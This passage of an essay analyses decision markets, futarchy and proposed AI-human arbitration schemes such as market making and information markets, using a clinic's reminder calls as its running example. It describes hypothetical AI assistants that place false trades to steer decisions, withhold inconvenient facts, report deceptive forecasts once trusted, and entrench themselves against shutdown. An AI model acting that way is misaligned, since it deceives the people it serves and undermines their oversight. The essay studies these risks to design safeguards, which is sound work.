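Traders may also change the decision on purpose. Suppose the clinic ignores the cost of the calls and chooses whichever option has the lower price, meaning the lower estimated chance of many missed appointments. It runs both markets with Hanson's market maker and b = 100. The price with the calls is $0.30, which the assistant knows is right. The price without them is $0.70, but the assistant has evidence that the true probability is 0.40.

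If the assistant honestly moves the second price to 0.40, the clinic will keep the calls, which is the better choice. But then the exchange will cancel the trade and the assistant will earn nothing for its evidence. Suppose it also pushes the price with the calls up from 0.30 to 0.41. The clinic now ends the calls, the honest trade counts, and the assistant expects to earn

100 × [0.4 ln(0.40/0.70) + 0.6 ln(0.60/0.30)] ≈ $19.

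The false trade costs the assistant nothing because the exchange cancels the market in which it was made. The assistant has earned $19 by raising the risk of many missed appointments from 0.30 to 0.40, and it needed no stake in the calls to do so.

Another trader could correct the false price if there were time, but would expect to make less than $3 by doing so. Changing the market maker's formula doesn't solve the problem either. The researcher Rubi Hudson mentions that the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm reached an impossibility result for decision markets of this kind in 2010.

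Refunds also make it cheap to block a change. When the manager pushed down the price in the earlier example, the trade cost an average of $13 because the calls stopped and the trade was not refunded. An assistant that wanted to keep the calls could buy the no-calls contract until its price reached $0.95. If the clinic then kept the calls, nobody would find out that the forecast was wrong, and the assistant would get all its money back and could do the same thing next quarter.

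Hanson admits that supporters of an unpopular proposal may never get the chance to prove themselves right. He replies that other traders can always step in before the deadline, and that supporters can try the idea on a smaller scale first. The first reply works only if those traders have enough money to push the price past the threshold, since stopping short of it earns them nothing. The second suits a chain of clinics well, since the chain could end the calls at one branch.

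### Sometimes choosing at random

An organisation can remove the reward for steering by occasionally ignoring the prices. Suppose it takes each action a with some probability φₐ, which is never zero, and divides all payments in that action's market by φₐ. If a trader expects to earn Sₐ from an ordinary bet on action a, the total expected payment is

Σ φₐ × (Sₐ / φₐ) = Σ Sₐ.

The probabilities cancel, so the trader gains nothing by changing them and does best by giving an honest forecast for every action. Yiling Chen and her co-authors developed this remedy.

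Say the clinic follows the prices 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time. If the assistant honestly corrects the price for the option without the calls, its trade will count in only one case in twenty but will pay twenty times as much, so it still expects to make $19. Pushing the other price up to 0.41 would now cost it nearly $3 on average and gain it nothing.

The multiplied payments are expensive, though. With b = 100, the clinic could lose at most $69 on an ordinary market, but almost $1,400 if it has to multiply payments by twenty. Traders also need enough money to cover losses twenty times as large. The clinic could reduce b to 5, but then traders would earn very little for improving the forecast of the option it will probably choose.

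Choosing by die also means the organisation must sometimes take the option it believes is worse. If the better option is worth an extra $2,000 a quarter, taking the worse one 5% of the time costs an average of $100 a quarter, which the clinic can afford. A government could hardly use a die to decide whether to start a war. Whoever is in charge must obey the die, because if traders expect the manager to overrule it, they will expect bets on the rejected option never to pay out.

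Overcoming Bias instead suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes the market would have approved, because leaving things as they are is usually less dangerous than adopting a change that looks bad. Hanson expects these rejections to give good estimates of what happens without the change.

A reader asked whether the market would also have to separate the random rejections from the ordinary ones, and the clinic's figures suggest that it would. Suppose the manager plans to end the calls as before, but a die cancels 5% of those plans. The price with calls hardly moves, from $0.55 to $0.53, because most of the quarters with calls are still busy ones. But a separate contract that counts only when the die keeps the calls going would be worth

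0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.15.

The price without calls is still $0.25, so the gap is now the correct 10 points. But the die would cancel a plan in only one quarter out of forty, or about once in ten years, so traders would be tying up money for a bet that almost never counts.

A chain of 200 clinics could avoid the wait by picking ten branches at random each quarter. Those ten would in effect be a small randomised trial, and the market would forecast its result before anyone had to act. If the chain announced that only bets on those ten would count, traders could bet the same money on all 200 branches.

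The chain should still scale up the payments. Suppose it didn't, and a random draw settled bets at their ordinary size in 1% of cases, choosing each option half the time, while managers followed the prices 80% of the time otherwise. A supplier who wanted a $1,000 order would have about a 79% chance of winning it by faking a price, and would lose money on the false bets only 0.5% of the time. The supplier could therefore afford to risk almost $160,000 on them. An honest trader correcting the price would have to tie up a similar sum for the same 0.5% chance of a reward.

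### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson proposes a zero-sum contest between forecasters to get honest conditional forecasts without choosing actions at random. Each forecaster states the chance that patients will miss many appointments with the calls and without them. After the clinic has chosen, each forecaster receives its own score minus its rival's, so one can gain only what the other loses.

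Suppose both forecasters know that the true figures are 0.30 with the calls and 0.40 without them. In the market, the assistant earned $19 by steering the clinic towards the option whose old price it could improve, but here there is no old price. If it lies about the first figure to make the clinic end the calls, both forecasters will receive the same score for forecasting 0.40, and the difference between their scores will be zero. If it also lies about the second figure, it will expect to score worse than its honest rival.

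The contest also weakens the incentive to make attendance more predictable. Hudson points out that a more predictable world helps both forecasters equally, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

This depends on the rival knowing as much as the assistant does. If the rival still believed the figure without the calls was 0.70, the assistant could steer the clinic towards ending them and earn its $19 at the rival's expense. If the assistant secretly changed the bookings, its score would improve and the rival's wouldn't. People rarely have identical information, but two copies of one AI model with the same records nearly do, so a copy is a useful rival even though it adds almost nothing to the accuracy of a forecast. The copies would still share their mistakes, and two forecasters who are wrong in the same way both score zero.

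Hudson doubts that an organisation with such a contest would need a decision market, because it could ask the experts. That seems right for the clinic, which has a handful of informed people and programs. The main reason to open a market to everyone is to find informed people it hasn't already identified.

### Trials so far

Most attempts to govern by futarchy have come from cryptocurrency organisations, such as MetaDAO and Optimism. In a common version, the organisation measures welfare by the price of its own token. Each proposal opens two markets in the token, one where trades count only if the proposal passes and one where they count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the token's price is higher in the first market. Using the token price avoids arguments about what to measure, and the price is available at any moment.

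A proposer can also easily influence a token's price. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to raise the price of the "pass" token without creating matching value for its holders. For example, someone who wants a grant could promise to buy many tokens if the grant goes through. The article concludes that people have to review proposals before they go to the market, so such a system can't yet be both open to everyone and fully automatic. At the clinic, the owner is the natural person to do this review.

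Manifold users have tested futarchy in a rock paper scissors match. Each round, one player, Tumbles, chose a move and recorded it in a form he couldn't change. Other users then traded three contracts, one for each possible reply, that would pay if Manifold won the whole match. Manifold played the reply whose contract had the highest price. That contract stayed open, and buyers of the other two got their money back. Tumbles could also trade, and so could mislead the others about his move, except in the last 12 hours of each round.

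The market won four rounds to three. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* rightly doubts that this was a meaningful test, since a player who picked moves at random would win such a match half the time. The trial does show that a market can make seven decisions on schedule against an opponent who can trade in it.

*0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes a test closer to the clinic's problem, in which the author opened subsidised markets on the results of randomised self-experiments, ran two of the experiments, and scored the forecasts. Taken at face value, 0.836 bits is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 to 1, which is weaker evidence than one result of the clinic's bet. The author also admits using bad statistical practice to get a positive number for the title. The design is more promising than the result, though. A market can rank many possible experiments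 when only a few will be run, and because those are randomised, they measure effects and not just correlations.

AI safety researchers have also used decision markets to choose what to work on. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) announced that the start-up would use a prediction market to select its projects for a mentoring programme, MARS 4.0. The start-up published the proposals on 30 September, invited outsiders to trade on which might succeed, and planned to choose the best within two weeks.

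Geodesic said it would not make any of the choices at random. It argued that the options were similar in kind, that the market would make the decision, and that the mentors were trading, as Hanson advises. These are good reasons to expect little selection bias, but they don't address steering, since a trader with special knowledge about one project earns nothing from that knowledge unless the project is chosen. The trial also can't show whether the market chose better than the mentors would have, because nobody will see how the rejected projects would have done.

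In Optimism's 2025 experiment, a futarchy market and the organisation's Grants Council chose from the same pool of projects, so Optimism could compare how much each set of picks grew afterwards. A chain of clinics could make a similar comparison by letting markets decide about reminder calls at a random half of its branches and managers decide at the rest. If the branches where markets decided lost less money over a year, that would be good evidence that futarchy suits decisions like this one.

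### Paying people to cause rare events

Prediction markets pay the highest returns on correct bets that unlikely events will happen. A trader who buys a contract at $0.01 and then causes the event earns 99 times the stake, while a trader who bets against it at $0.99 and prevents it earns about 1%. Destroying something is often easier than protecting it, so a market on many unlikely disasters could reward saboteurs heavily and guards very little.

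One suggested remedy is to make the buyer lock up as much money as they could win. The buyer of a one-cent contract would deposit another 98 cents, which the exchange would return whatever happened. A buyer who then caused the event would earn 99 cents on the 99 cents locked up, a return of 100% instead of 9,900%. But because the deposit is certain to come back, a lender could safely advance it, which would undo most of the effect. The rule would also discourage honest traders who have noticed that an unlikely event is more likely than it seems.

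Futarchy's main contracts are less dangerous than contracts on single disasters because they pay in proportion to a broad measure of welfare. Suppose the contract trades at $0.50 and a saboteur can reduce national welfare from 0.50 to 0.45, an enormous loss. By betting against welfare, the saboteur makes only 5 cents for every 50 cents at risk.

Hanson adds that stock markets already reward this sort of crime, and that it almost never happens. The closest case he found was that of Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber, who set off a destructive program on about a thousand of its computers in 2002. He had spent $20,000 on options that would pay if the share price fell. The attack caused $3 million in damage, but the price didn't fall and the authorities soon caught him. Hanson thinks that few people can seriously harm a company, let alone a country, and that people with that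 ability usually prefer extortion.

His argument is convincing for nations but weaker for the small contracts that market arbitration needs, because one person could easily make a particular surgery run late or a particular computer fail. The clinic should avoid offering contracts on accidents to people who could cause them. Where it needs such a forecast, it can cap the stakes at a few dollars.

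### Bets that nobody can collect

A contract on human extinction is defective because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. Futarchy has the same defect even if none of its contracts are about extinction, because all its prices leave out the futures in which nobody pays.

Suppose welfare will be 0.50 without a new policy. With the policy, it will be 0.55 if people survive, but there is a 10% chance that everyone dies. If extinction counts as zero, expected welfare with the policy is 0.9 × 0.55, or 0.495, so the country should reject it. But traders care only about the cases in which their contracts pay, so they will price the contract at $0.55 with the policy and $0.50 without it, and the policy will become law.

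A milder form of the problem arises whenever an event changes what money is worth. If money would buy half as much after a war, so would the winnings from a bet on war, and traders would bid too little. Anyone who knows how much value money would lose can correct the price. This fails for extinction, because money would be worth nothing and the correction would require dividing by zero. The clinic would have the same problem if it asked its staff to bet on whether it will go bankrupt, using credits they can exchange for days off. The credits would be worthless if the clinic closed, so the price would be too low.

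Ordinary markets might reveal some of the risk indirectly. If traders thought there was a 10% chance of extinction on a certain date, they should pay about 10% less for perishable goods delivered after it. But someone who noticed that prices didn't reflect the danger could make little money by correcting them, so we have no strong reason to expect such prices to be right.

Hanson would change the measure of welfare instead. Each year an official body would estimate how likely various kinds of destruction had been, even though they hadn't happened, and measured welfare would be lower after a year of narrow escapes. Traders could then bet on those estimates and collect. They would predict lower welfare under a policy that created a 10% risk of extinction if they expected the officials to recognise that risk later.

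This makes the bets payable, but it moves the hard part of the forecast to the officials. If they underestimate a danger, traders will do best by underestimating it too, even if they understand the danger better than the officials do.

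## Designs for AI-human arbitration, and where they fail

In several schemes, AI systems earn rewards for predicting what people will conclude, much as traders in Hanson's extinction markets would bet on what officials will later estimate. Researchers hope such schemes will help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than the people overseeing them. The schemes are still mostly proposals and small trials. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

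### Predicting what a person will finally believe

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed one such scheme in *AI safety via market making* (2020). It needs a person and two AI models, a forecaster and an adversary. If the question is whether the clinic's patients will stay away without reminder calls, training works like this:

1. The forecaster predicts what probability the manager will give at the end.
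2. The adversary writes the argument that it expects to change this prediction most, in either direction.
3. The forecaster reads the argument and predicts again.
4. They repeat this until the predictions stop changing.
5. The manager reads all the arguments and states a final probability, h.

Write pₜ for the prediction in round t. The forecaster scores

h ln pₜ + (1 − h) ln(1 − pₜ)

in each round, so it does best by predicting h. The adversary earns |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, the size of the change it caused. After training on many questions, the developers discard the adversary and put new questions to the forecaster.

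Hubinger compares the adversary to a trader who can change the event being bet on. Suppose a contract on the manager's final opinion costs $0.55 and the adversary has $100. If it can argue the probability up to 0.80, it can expect to make $45 by buying the contract first. If it can argue the probability down to 0.30, it can expect to make $56 by buying the opposite contract first. The ability to change the outcome spoiled the clinic's bet on attendance, but here it rewards the adversary for presenting its arguments. When no argument will move the price, the price already reflects every argument the adversary could find.

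The adversary has to be short-sighted. If it had notes on twenty patients and released them one at a time, the forecast would go up and down with each one, and these movements would total far more than the single change caused by a summary. Hubinger wants training to include checks that neither model plans ahead. He would also let each round's adversary question a saved copy of the previous round's adversary and earn a reward for exposing a lie.

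A reader of the post objected that market making requires too much of the person. In debate, a related method, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge only has to decide which argument is better. Suppose the systems disagree about the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. One debater states the sum of each half, the other picks the half that is wrong, and after ten steps they are arguing about one number, which the judge can read. In market making, the person would have to follow about a thousand additions.

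Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the forecaster's own answers for the two halves. This works if those answers are right, but two wrong answers can also support each other. For example, "2 + 5 = 8" and "8 − 5 = 2" each follow from the other.

The predictions might also never settle. If the forecaster were always right, the adversary would earn nothing, so it might do better by choosing its arguments unpredictably. Some questions also take people far longer to think through than any training session lasts. Another reader imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea. A forecaster might accurately predict that person's opinion after an afternoon of arguments, but people are still working on the question more than three centuries later.

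### A trial with no person in it

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version on existing language models, without training them. A model answered a question with a probability, a copy of it wrote one sentence intended to move that probability as far as possible, and the first model answered again. This continued until the model had given ten answers or its last three were within 0.2 of each other. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the first answer to the last, in percentage points.

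| Model family | Common misconceptions | General knowledge | Everyday dilemmas | Moral common sense | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Medium-sized models often gained the most. Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model improved by 11 to 18 points on every test, while GPT-4.1 never gained more than 2.5 points and lost accuracy on two tests. Across all models and tests, accuracy fell in 22 of 80 cases. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8 points higher than with debate, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting accuracy.

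These gains may not come from the arguments, because they are measured against a model's first answer, and a model that simply reconsidered several times might have improved too. The stopping rule is also loose, since answers of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.64 count as settled even though they fall on both sides of 0.50.

More importantly, the models predicted the right answer rather than what a person would come to believe, so the trial can't show whether people who read the arguments would end up closer to the truth. Gho and colleagues also instructed the arguing model not to make anything up, so they have yet to test the method on a model that lies.

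### Paying for the correction as well as the claim

Many decisions require more than estimating one probability. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making to any decision by paying AI systems for useful information.

An assistant can mislead its user with true statements. Suppose a manager puts the chance of a computer failure next month at 0.10. The assistant knows that a clinic with the same software had a failure, which would raise the manager's estimate to 0.40, and that the software has since been partly fixed, which would lower the estimate to 0.20. Suppose also that the manager pays for information according to how useful it seems on hearing it. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, news of the failure alone seems worth $31, while news of the failure and the fix together seems worth $4, so the assistant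 earns more by not mentioning the fix.

In the proposed mechanism, copies of the AI speak in turn until none of them expects to gain by adding anything. After each statement, the manager notes what they would now decide. At the end, the manager uses everything they have heard to judge how much each statement improved the decision. If xₙ is the decision after statement n, U is how well a decision turns out and cₙ is the price of the statement, the copy that made it earns

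E[U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁) | everything heard] − cₙ.

If the first copy mentions only the failure, the second can earn $9 by mentioning the fix, which leaves the first with a $5 loss. The first would have earned $4 by mentioning both, so it no longer has a reason to hide the fix.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also describe a case where the mechanism fails. Suppose the assistant is right that the calls should continue, but a cheap, misleading statistic would persuade the manager otherwise, and only a $5,000 study could refute it. If the right decision is worth $2,000, no copy will pay for the study. The first copy can foresee this, so it never makes the correct argument. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the harm from such failures can't exceed the cost of defending the truth, which would be reassuring for questions that are cheap to investigate.

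### A jury that checks a sample

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested in 2025 that AI should be the engine and humans the steering wheel. In this design, people make a few careful judgements, and AI systems compete to predict what those people would say about everything else. The LessWrong post *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment* recommends this as a way to align AI, because only models that predict their operators' decisions gain power.

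Ethereum's supporters have used the idea to divide money among open-source software projects. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes the process:

1. Developers build models that estimate how much credit each project deserves, and trade on the estimates.
2. Jurors compare projects in pairs and say how many times more valuable one is than the other.
3. A committee chooses the judgements with the best reasons.
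4. Those judgements settle the traders' bets, and the market prices determine how much money each project gets.

In a trial in late 2025, jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 projects, and traders bet over $10,000. Ten developers received money to trade with; five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers put about $44,000 into the market to make trading easier and got about $38,000 back, so the forecasts cost them about $6,000. The next round had $350,000 to give away among 98 projects, but a mid-round update reported only $1,500 in trades.

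The organisers argue that a project can't profitably inflate its own price, because other traders will bet against it. In their example, a project is due $35,000 and should pass 20% of this on to the software it depends on. It could keep that $7,000 by pushing the price of its own share up to 100%, but it would lose up to 20 cents on each contract it bought when the jurors settled on 80%. This deterrent is weak in a small market. If buying 5,000 contracts were enough to move the price, the project would lose at most $1,000 to gain $7,000.

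The jury has had problems too. Allan Niemerg, who built the jurors' current app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors in the trial disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. They also exaggerated how much more valuable it was. The median juror's answer made one project five times as valuable as the other, but the ratios that best fitted all the answers together had a median of only 1.8. One juror rated a project 999 times as valuable as another, which would have given it about a quarter of all the money. Experts were also reluctant to take part, and only about 20 people completed the whole process, even though Buterin helped publicise the new app.

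Niemerg's app shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project, which they liked, and an AI model's recommendation. Software maintainers who judge their own project's dependencies start from a table an AI has filled in, and the same AI estimates set the market's opening prices. If people mostly accept these suggestions, the market will look accurate because the jury and the traders have copied the same source. The organisers could measure the influence of the recommendations by hiding them from a random half of the jurors.

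The choice of questions for the jury also matters. *Deep Funding* outlines a version in which juries would check markets whose prices had swung a lot, or whose outcome someone had paid them to decide. But if all the AI traders make the same mistake, the price will barely move and the jury may never review that market, so some of the checks should be random.

At the clinic, this design would suit a question such as which of 600 patients most need a reminder. Two nurses and a doctor could rank 30 of them, and AI systems could predict the ranking of the rest. The panel would be much less useful for forecasting attendance, because the clinic can check those forecasts against the booking log.

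### The trainer as a trader

A proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, would let a person trade inside the AI system. It builds on logical induction, a mathematical model of reasoning in which small programs bet on statements and the market prices serve as the reasoner's beliefs. Programs that bet well become richer and gain more influence over the prices.

An AI that learns only from rewards can learn the wrong behavior. If the clinic's assistant gets a reward whenever the manager is pleased, it may learn to run the bookings well or to hide bad news. Both can earn the same rewards, so rewards alone may never distinguish between them. In the proposed system, the trainer could add any trader to the internal market, including one that works out what the "hide bad news" program will buy and makes the opposite trades.

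The assistant would also have to learn which corrections are legitimate, because otherwise it could manipulate the trainer into making a correction that suited it. The proposal is a sketch, with no proof yet that such a system would learn well, and it describes this kind of feedback as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

One critic replied that a market in beliefs is the wrong place to correct an AI's goals. Training continually adjusts the beliefs to improve prediction, so the system may learn to bypass a correction that makes its predictions worse.

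The clinic's Kelly bets left the manager with only 6% of the money. That is a good result if the manager was wrong about attendance, but an instruction not to hide bad news shouldn't lose its force because the person who gave it is a poor forecaster. The trainer could have an unlimited budget, but then the correction would be an order, not a bet. It seems better to give orders about conduct openly and use the market for questions of fact.

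### When AI systems disagree with each other

Alexander argued in 2026 that people will soon be able to get accurate forecasts from an ordinary AI system, without a market. He still expects markets to be useful when AI systems disagree, such as when one person's AI predicts that a candidate will be a good president and another's predicts the opposite. A company may have biased its model, a government may have required it to, or the training data may have been skewed. Alexander would trust the AI that wins money from the others, or simply use the market price. He also expects AI to make forecasting so cheap that hundreds of programs could bet on questions too small to interest human traders.

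For most of the clinic's questions, this is probably needlessly complicated, as some forecasters think, because anyone can ask five AI systems for a probability and take the median. But the median can ignore a system with better information. Suppose four systems have only the booking log and estimate 0.80, while a fifth also has the nurse's notes and estimates 0.30. The median is still 0.80. If all five had equal budgets and followed Kelly's rule, the price would be 0.70, and it would move further towards the fifth system's estimates on later questions if that system kept winning.

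An average weighted by past scores would do the same without any betting. The better argument for an open market is that it can attract a system the manager didn't know about, and that the manager can't exclude one that disagrees. This openness matters more for a disputed national policy than for reminder calls. It doesn't help when every AI trader shares the same error, because then nobody is there to profit by betting against it.

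### A user who expects to lose

Suppose the manager realises that the assistant is nearly always the better forecaster. Selling a contract worth $0.80 for $0.55 loses 25 cents on average. Selling 100 such contracts in each of twenty disputes a year would lose the manager about $500. A sensible manager would stop betting, and would also stop objecting if betting were the only way to object.

An AI may also win a bet because of how it is worded. When an AI agent that trades on Manifold was asked by its owner where its profits came from, it credited its close reading of the contract terms, which people tend to skim. An AI's account of its own methods is weak evidence, but the advantage is plausible. At the clinic, the assistant could win because the terms count a patient who cancelled 23 hours ahead as having missed the appointment, even though the manager was thinking of patients who don't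 show up.

But the manager doesn't have to take every bet. Suppose the price is 0.80 and the manager, who knows about the nurse's private calls, believes 0.45. If the manager moves the price to 0.45 using Hanson's market maker with b = 100, they gain $101 if patients turn up and lose $58 if they don't. Given their belief, they expect to gain about $30 on average. Someone who would lose most bets can still do well on the few questions where they know more than the AI, as long as they can skip the others without a penalty.

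Decision weights limit the manager's influence more. Once the manager's weight falls to 0.06, even a report of 0 lowers the combined forecast only from 0.77 to 0.75. The manager will then have more influence by telling the assistant about the nurse than by stating a number.

### An AI with nothing to lose

An assistant that forecasts badly is given less weight, even if it doesn't mind losing. This protects the clinic from an assistant that is bad at forecasting, but not from one that forecasts honestly until it has enough weight to decide something it cares about.

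Suppose the assistant has earned a weight of 0.94 and wants the calls to stop. It believes that patients will stay away, with probability 0.80, but it reports 0.05. The manager still says 0.30, so the combined forecast is

0.94 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.065,

and the calls stop. If patients then miss more than 15% of their appointments, the assistant's weight falls only to 0.72. It has got what it wanted and still outweighs the manager. The clinic should therefore limit how large a decision the weights can determine, whatever the assistant's record.

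The developer may also replace the model halfway through the quarter. The old weight was based on the old model's record, and the new version may be worse on the clinic's questions even if it is better on average. The clinic could give the new version a starting weight between 0.50 and the old weight, then adjust it as the new version builds its own record.

### A decision that can't wait

The manager has to decide this week, but the contract settles in April. An outsider who trusts the two forecasts equally would put the probability at 0.55. With a possible loss of $10,000, stopping the calls costs $5,500 on average and keeping them costs $4,000, so the clinic should keep them for now.

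It might be worth paying to find out more first. If the clinic could learn whose number was right, it would keep the calls when the assistant was right, at a cost of $4,000, and stop them when the manager was right, at an average cost of $3,000. The average of the two is $3,500, $500 less than the cost of deciding now. So a $1,500 trial isn't worth running for one quarter's decision, but it would pay for itself after three quarters if the clinic faces the same choice each time.

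Similarly, the bet settles too late to inform this decision, but the result improves the next one. That doesn't help with a choice the clinic makes only once, such as signing a ten-year lease. The clinic would then have to rely on the parties' records on other questions, or prefer an option it could cheaply reverse.

### When a mistaken opinion settles the bet

Hubinger's forecaster predicts the manager's final opinion, including any mistakes in it. Suppose a vivid story about an empty waiting room convinces 60% of managers that patients will stay away, and no rebuttal changes their minds. A forecaster that predicts 0.60 will be perfectly calibrated about managers' opinions, but its prediction won't measure how likely patients are to stay away. This is a realistic danger, given how persuasive the always-wrong assistant was in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

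*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the people who judge AI outputs as fast becoming the weak link. They have to assess longer, more complex and more strategic outputs under time pressure, and training then builds their errors into the AI.

The clinic can measure how serious this is by mixing in questions whose answers are already known, such as what happened at other clinics that ended their calls. Suppose the manager hears arguments from both sides on twenty of these and is right about fourteen. If the manager is equally reliable whichever answer is true, their opinion on a new question favours the answer they pick by 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. If the manager is right about only ten, their opinion shouldn't settle anything. The AI systems mustn't be able to tell which questions are tests, or they could save their misleading arguments for the others.

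### An AI that can't give its reasons

Suppose the assistant also works for the surgery next door and knows in confidence that the surgery will close in February. Its patients will move to the clinic, waits will get longer, and more people will probably miss their appointments. The assistant can't tell the manager any of this, but if it suddenly raises its forecast from 0.30 to 0.80, the manager may guess that something has happened nearby.

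Without reasons, the manager also can't tell how much to trust a number. Hossain and colleagues discuss a related scheme that pays for reasons instead of forecasts, because traders' beliefs often draw on overlapping information, and a forecast doesn't show which part is new. If the 0.80 came from the booking log the manager has already studied, it should change the manager's mind less than if it came from next door. An assistant with no good reason could also claim that its reason was confidential.

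A third party could check the evidence. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh build on a scheme called the Information Bazaar, in which a language model inspects information for a buyer and decides whether to buy it. The clinic could have a separate model read the neighbour's plans, report only whether they support the forecast, and then delete its copy. That model might not know, for example, that the surgery has arranged for another practice to take its patients. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that an inspector can lack such context, and would let it consult further sources before deciding.

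Even a plain "yes" from the inspector reveals some information, so the surgery next door would have to agree. If it refuses, the assistant should forecast without using the secret, or not bet if it can't do that.

### What winning entitles the AI to do

If the assistant wins, it has shown that it forecast attendance better, but not how much the clinic should pay to avoid missed appointments. It also won't have to answer to patients or staff if the decision goes badly. A good record is a reason to consider the assistant's advice seriously, but even a perfect record wouldn't give it the power to act, which has to come from the people who run the clinic.

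They could make the market's result binding, advisory, or a trigger for review. A binding result decides whether the calls continue. An advisory result goes to the manager, who can ignore it. Under a review rule, the manager decides, but the owner must review any plan that goes against the price before it takes effect.

Suppose the clinic makes 100 decisions like this one, and in 30 of them the manager's choice differs from the one implied by the market price. Suppose also that the price implies the right choice in 20 of those 30, a wrong choice costs $2,000, and a review takes $100 worth of the owner's time.

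| Rule | Wrong choices in the 30 disputes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | 10 | $20,000 |
| Advisory, and the manager always ignores the price | 20 | $40,000 |
| Advisory, and the manager follows the price in a random half | 15 | $30,000 |
| Review, and the owner is right in 25 cases | 5 | $13,000 |
| Review, and the owner always sides with the price | 10 | $23,000 |

With these figures, owner review is better than a binding market result only if it leads to at least two fewer mistakes. An owner who approves every market result adds $3,000 in costs without preventing any mistakes.

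A binding result carries risks that the averages leave out. Anyone who can move the price can make the decision, which is a serious weakness in a market with so few traders. A binding rule also keeps the values the clinic had when it wrote the rule. If the manager later lowers the value of the loss from $10,000 to $6,000, the threshold should rise from 0.40 to 0.67. At a price of 0.55, the old rule would still keep the calls, even though the price is below the new threshold. Binding results make most sense for small, frequent decisions that the clinic can reverse.

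When a market's results are only advisory, the manager keeps the final decision and can easily ignore them. Google, Hewlett-Packard and other companies have run internal prediction markets, but almost none lasted, partly because managers preferred forecasts they could control and adjust. Leaving the final decision to the manager also brings back the selection bias that Hanson hoped to limit by letting the market decide.

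A review rule saves the owner's attention for the cases that need it. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models the human as an active player in a game with the AI, offers some theoretical support for this. It proves that minimal oversight can be compatible with safety guarantees under certain conditions. At the clinic, the assistant could avoid a review by keeping the price just on the manager's side of the threshold, so the owner should also review some decisions at random, along with any that would be hard to undo.

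While the owner considers a case, the assistant could have permission to keep the calls running for up to a week, which would cost about $300. This would let the assistant act against the manager's wishes, but only in a small way, and the owner could revoke the permission.

The owner of an AI assistant should be able to read its forecast, disagree, and switch it off without having to win a bet. Suppose the owner wants to switch it off because it seems likely to make too many booking errors next quarter. Whether it will is a factual question, and the assistant may well be better at forecasting its own errors. But if the owner had to win a bet first, an assistant that was good at winning bets, honestly or otherwise, could stay in place indefinitely.
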